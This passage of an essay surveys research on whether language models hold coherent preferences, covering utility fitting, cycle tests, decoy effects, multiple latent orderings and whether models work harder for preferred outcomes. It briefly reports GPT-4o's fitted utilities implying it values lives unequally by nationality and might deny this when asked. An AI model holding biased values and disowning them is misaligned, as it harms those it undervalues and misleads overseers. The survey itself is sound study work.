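Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tried a version with smaller sums on 72 people in 1979. 82% chose a certain 2,400 Israeli pounds over a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. But 83% preferred a 33% chance of 2,500 to a 34% chance of 2,400. At least 61% of the participants made both choices and so violated independence.

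Tversky had looked for cycles in an experiment published in 1969. He used five gambles whose prizes fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents while the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. He showed the chances as slices of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to win. One student chose the gamble with the larger prize in 75% to 85% of the comparisons between neighbours. If these preferences were transitive, the student would also have preferred the $5.00 gamble to the $4.00 one, but the student chose it only 15% of the time. The chances of winning differed too little between neighbours to matter, but the difference between the $5.00 and $4.00 gambles was hard to ignore.

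Tversky had selected eight of 18 students because a preliminary session suggested that they might choose this way, so his results don't show how common cycles are. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) summarises later research, which found that people violate transitivity mostly when they value the options about equally. Gross violations are rare once researchers allow for noise in people's answers. Transitivity therefore describes people's choices fairly well, and better than independence does.

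### Fitting a utility function to a language model

If someone picks coffee over tea eight times out of ten, a fixed score for each drink can't explain the other two choices. In a random utility model, each option's utility on a given occasion is its fixed score plus a random amount, and the person picks the option with the higher utility.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) applied this method to 23 language models in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed each model two outcomes, asked which it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times and swapped the order of the options. The outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, so they asked about only some of them, concentrating on outcomes that had few comparisons so far or seemed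 close in value.

In their model, the utility of each outcome follows a bell curve with its own mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] ÷ √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below z. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the variances add up to 1 and the probability is Φ(1), or about 0.84. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses a simpler version in which every outcome has a variance of 1. The same difference in means then gives Φ(1/√2), or about 0.76. A difference in utility therefore doesn't determine the probability unless the amount of noise is also known.

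Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' choices fitted a utility function better. They also checked sets of three outcomes for cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of these sets, since two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles. The largest models produced cycles less than 1% of the time.

They also tested the models on gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. In more capable models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

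The fitted utilities also implied some disturbing trade-offs, such as GPT-4o giving up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers note that the model might deny this preference if asked directly. They calculated the rate from a curve fitted to many choices about different numbers of lives, so it depends on how large the differences in utility are, which is harder to establish than how the model ranks the outcomes.

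Some of the coherence comes from averaging over the order of the options. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option was listed as A. Mazeika and colleagues count this as indifference, and they have good evidence. GPT-4o consistently chose the money when it rose to $10,000 and the car when the money fell to $1,000. Treating such answers as 50–50 also made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices. But a user asks a question in only one order, and that order may determine the answer.

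### Harder tests of coherence

A model could have few preference cycles among 500 fixed outcomes and still respond strangely to slight variations on them. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, note that philosophers often regard fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices as easy. If someone prefers a restored forest to a new museum, she should normally still prefer the forest if it were restored more thoroughly. If she chose the museum instead, her preferences would form a cycle, because she prefers the better forest to the ordinary one and the ordinary one to the museum.

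Ajayi and colleagues took 100 of the outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had an AI model write three weaker and three stronger versions of each. They compared all seven versions with 30 other statements. A series of seven passed if the model never chose a stronger version less often than a weaker one:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
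| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning before answering helped every model. Size didn't reliably help, since Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 in both conditions.

The pass mark is strict in that a series fails if the model chooses one version 50% of the time and the next 48%, but lenient in that a series passes if the model chooses every version 100% of the time. AI models did much of the work of deciding which versions were stronger, although people reviewed the whole set. Nobody gave people the same test, so we can't tell whether 58.6% is unusually low.

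Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve language models to choose between investment portfolios. Each question gave the average return and riskiness (standard deviation) of two portfolios, and the model answered with a single letter. A language model converts its internal scores for the possible tokens into probabilities using the same formula as a standard random utility model, so every language model has "utilities" within a single question. It is more informative to test whether these utilities stay the same from one question to the next.

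In most respects they did. The models always ranked a portfolio with a higher return and less risk above its rival. The share of consistent rankings among sets of three ranged from 85.7% for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 100% for four of the twelve models. All twelve were averse to risk, but to different degrees. Buchanan and Foster described a portfolio's utility as

average return − β × (standard deviation² + average return²)

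where a higher β means a stronger aversion to risk. Take one portfolio with an 8% return and a standard deviation of 15%, and another with 14% and 40%. With Qwen 3 8B's β of 0.0031, the riskier portfolio has the higher utility. With Ministral 3 8B's β of 0.0114, the safer one does.

The strength of the models' preferences was much less stable. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both others should not change the odds of choosing one of those two over the other. On a scale where 1 means no change, the models scored between 0.122 and 0.920. Marketing researchers have known since the 1980s that such decoys also influence people. When the two portfolios were identical, most models nearly always picked the same letter. Buchanan and Foster averaged over both orders of the options before checking most of the other conditions, as Mazeika and colleagues did.

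Ford and colleagues tested strength of preference directly, in dollars. They gave six models a description of a traveller's or tenant's preferences, then asked how much the person would pay for a particular flight, apartment or hotel room, and how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it as good as another.

Suppose a model estimates that a woman would pay up to $300 for a flight listed at $250, and up to $400 for one listed at $380. The first would leave her $50 better off and the second $20, so the second would have to be $30 cheaper to match the first. If the model's answer when asked directly is that the second could be $40 more expensive and still match the first, that answer contradicts its estimates, because it implies that the second flight is the better deal.

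No single set of dollar values fitted any model's answers across all groups of questions, even after 15 attempts at each question to reduce noise. With the best-fitting values, the typical error was 1.6% to 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, but 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels. In 2.1% to 12.5% of comparisons, depending on the model, the two kinds of question clearly favoured different offers.

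These answers were estimates of someone else's preferences, so they aren't evidence about what the models themselves prefer. People's stated prices also depend on how a question is asked, and Ford and colleagues suggest giving people the same questions to find out whether people or models are less consistent. For now, the order of a model's preferences seems more trustworthy than any exchange rate calculated from them.

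### One noisy ordering or several

A model that makes contradictory choices might have one preference ordering and a lot of noise, or it might switch between orderings. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tries to distinguish these cases using three probabilities.

Suppose a model chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. If each item has a fixed score and the noise is equally large for every item, A's lead over C is the sum of its lead over B and B's lead over C. The model should therefore confuse A and C least often. It should choose A over C at least 80% of the time, the larger of the two other probabilities. Someone who switches between orderings can break this rule. Imagine that a model uses each of these a third of the time:

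- A, then B, then C
- B, then C, then A
- C, then A, then B

An agent's choices can form a cycle even if it always chooses according to a transitive ordering. For example, an agent might use one of three orderings, picked at random with equal probability, for each choice: A over B over C, B over C over A, or C over A over B. It then chooses A over B two-thirds of the time and B over C two-thirds of the time, but A over C only one-third of the time. Majority voting can produce the same kind of cycle, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in the 18th century.

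Chawla and colleagues asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a self-driving car might hit. The self-driving car dilemmas came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment. For almost every combination of model and task, the choices broke the rule more than noise could explain, even when the researchers kept the wording and order of the options fixed. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

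Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering can explain these choices, whatever the noise. This conclusion is too strong, because their rule assumes equal noise for every item, and *Utility Engineering* gives each outcome its own variance. Suppose A, B and C have means of 1, 0.5 and 0, and variances of 0.125, 0.125 and 3.875. The formula then gives a probability of 0.84 for choosing A over B, 0.60 for B over C, and only 0.69 for A over C. These probabilities break the rule even though they come from a single ordering. A single ordering can't produce a true cycle under this formula, however, because the item with the higher mean is always chosen more than half the time. Cycles like GPT-OSS 20B's are therefore stronger evidence against a single ordering than violations of the rule alone.

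The researchers then fitted a model that allowed up to five orderings, each used for some share of the answers. It usually predicted choices between unseen pairs at least as well as a single ordering did, and its advantage was largest for half-lives and the Moral Machine. But several orderings don't necessarily mean several sets of values. In comparisons of city populations, DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third in some of its orderings and 41st in its main one. Denver is 19th, so the difference seems to come from confusion about a fact.

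They also analysed human answers to the Moral Machine. The most common ordering, with 59% of the answers, prioritised children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, prioritised law-abiding people of high status, such as doctors and executives, and a third accounted for the remaining 15%. The researchers calculated the perplexity of these shares, which counts the orderings but gives less weight to rarer ones. It was about 2.6 for humans, while the models ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

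This compares one model with many people, so the three orderings may belong to different people, each of whom is consistent. The theory also does not explain Gemma 4 31B's inconsistencies, because one ordering fitted its moral choices best, yet those choices broke the three-probability rule.

### Do models work for what they prefer?

If a woman says she would much rather save a forest than a car park, we expect her to act on that preference, perhaps by giving money or working harder. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether preferences inferred from language models' choices affect the models' behavior in this way in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*.

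They first repeated the method of *Utility Engineering* with seven models. The outcomes were government policies and numbers of lives saved, grouped by nationality, religion or animal species. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting.

The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese into English. The prompt described a competition and said that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three AI judges, who didn't see which outcome was on offer, chose the better entry. Zhou and Ackerman made the same kind of comparison for other changes to the prompt:

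| Change to the prompt | Compared with | Share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Request to make an effort | No such request | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The second shows that the models could do better work and that the judges could recognise it. Offering outcomes further apart in utility made no difference, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays. The models did no better with the prospect of saving 1,000 people than in a competition with nothing at stake.

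These models may have learned in training to do what users ask and to avoid helping with harm, which would explain the second and fourth results. The sponsor's offer isn't a request, and the models may have treated it as irrelevant or fictional. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the most advanced models because of the cost.

Nobody appears to have run the same experiment on people, but Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope published a similar one in 2018. They asked thousands of online workers to press two keys alternately for ten minutes, with one point for each pair of presses:

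| What workers earned for every 100 points | Average points |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 1,521 |
| 1 cent for the Red Cross | 1,907 |
| 10 cents for the Red Cross | 1,918 |
| 1 cent for themselves | 2,029 |
| 10 cents for themselves | 2,175 |

People worked about 25% harder for a small donation than for nothing, which is their clearest difference from the language models. Most people would presumably prefer a donation ten times larger, but offering one barely changed how hard they worked, so strong preferences don't guarantee extra effort in people either.

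Key presses measure effort, while Zhou and Ackerman measured quality, which incentives affect less. In 1999 Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth reviewed 74 experiments in which people were paid different amounts for performance. The most common result was no difference in average performance. Payment helped mainly in tasks where trying harder produces better results. The models wrote better essays when asked for effort, so essay writing seems to be one of those tasks, but a human trial with the same four tasks would make the comparison much fairer.

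Other experiments suggest that outcomes do affect some of models' behaviour. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that when a task leads to a donation, how long models persist depends on who receives the money. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers and used them to predict the final round of several games, when the models had nothing left to plan for. The answers had some bearing on behaviour but were an unreliable guide to it, and the predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the models would get for themselves.

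### What a utility function does and doesn't tell us

If a woman's choices between flights fit a utility function, we can predict her choice between two flights she has never compared. We would usually also expect her to pay extra for the flight she prefers and to be annoyed if the airline cancelled it. The representation theorem doesn't imply either. We expect them because people's choices, spending and feelings tend to go together, though less reliably than economists sometimes assume.

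A utility function that fits a language model's choices well can help predict its answers to further questions of the same kind, averaged over the order of the options. It doesn't yet support confident predictions about what the model would give up for an outcome, how it would respond to a stronger version of the same outcome, or how hard it will work. Researchers need to test each of these separately. Saying that a person and a model each have a utility function can therefore mean the same thing mathematically but justify different expectations about their behavior.

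Consistent preferences are also weak evidence of intelligence. A short program that always picks whichever outcome comes first in the alphabet has complete and transitive preferences, and a utility function would predict all its choices. Conversely, Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern expected utility theory, made choices inconsistent with the theory when he first saw Allais's problem. He later decided that he had made a mistake and changed his answer.

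Mazeika and colleagues found fewer preference cycles in models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge. A weak model may give contradictory answers because it misunderstands the questions, so incoherence can be a sign of low ability. But coherence is a poor way to rank capable systems. GPT-5.4 Mini was more coherent than the larger GPT-5.4 in Ajayi and colleagues' test, and the small Llama 3.1 8B ranked portfolios more consistently than Claude 4.5 Haiku in Buchanan and Foster's.

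A utility function specifies what an agent would count as success, but not how capable the agent is of achieving it. A beginner and a grandmaster both prefer winning at chess to drawing, and drawing to losing. They may even have the same utility function, but the grandmaster finds better moves.
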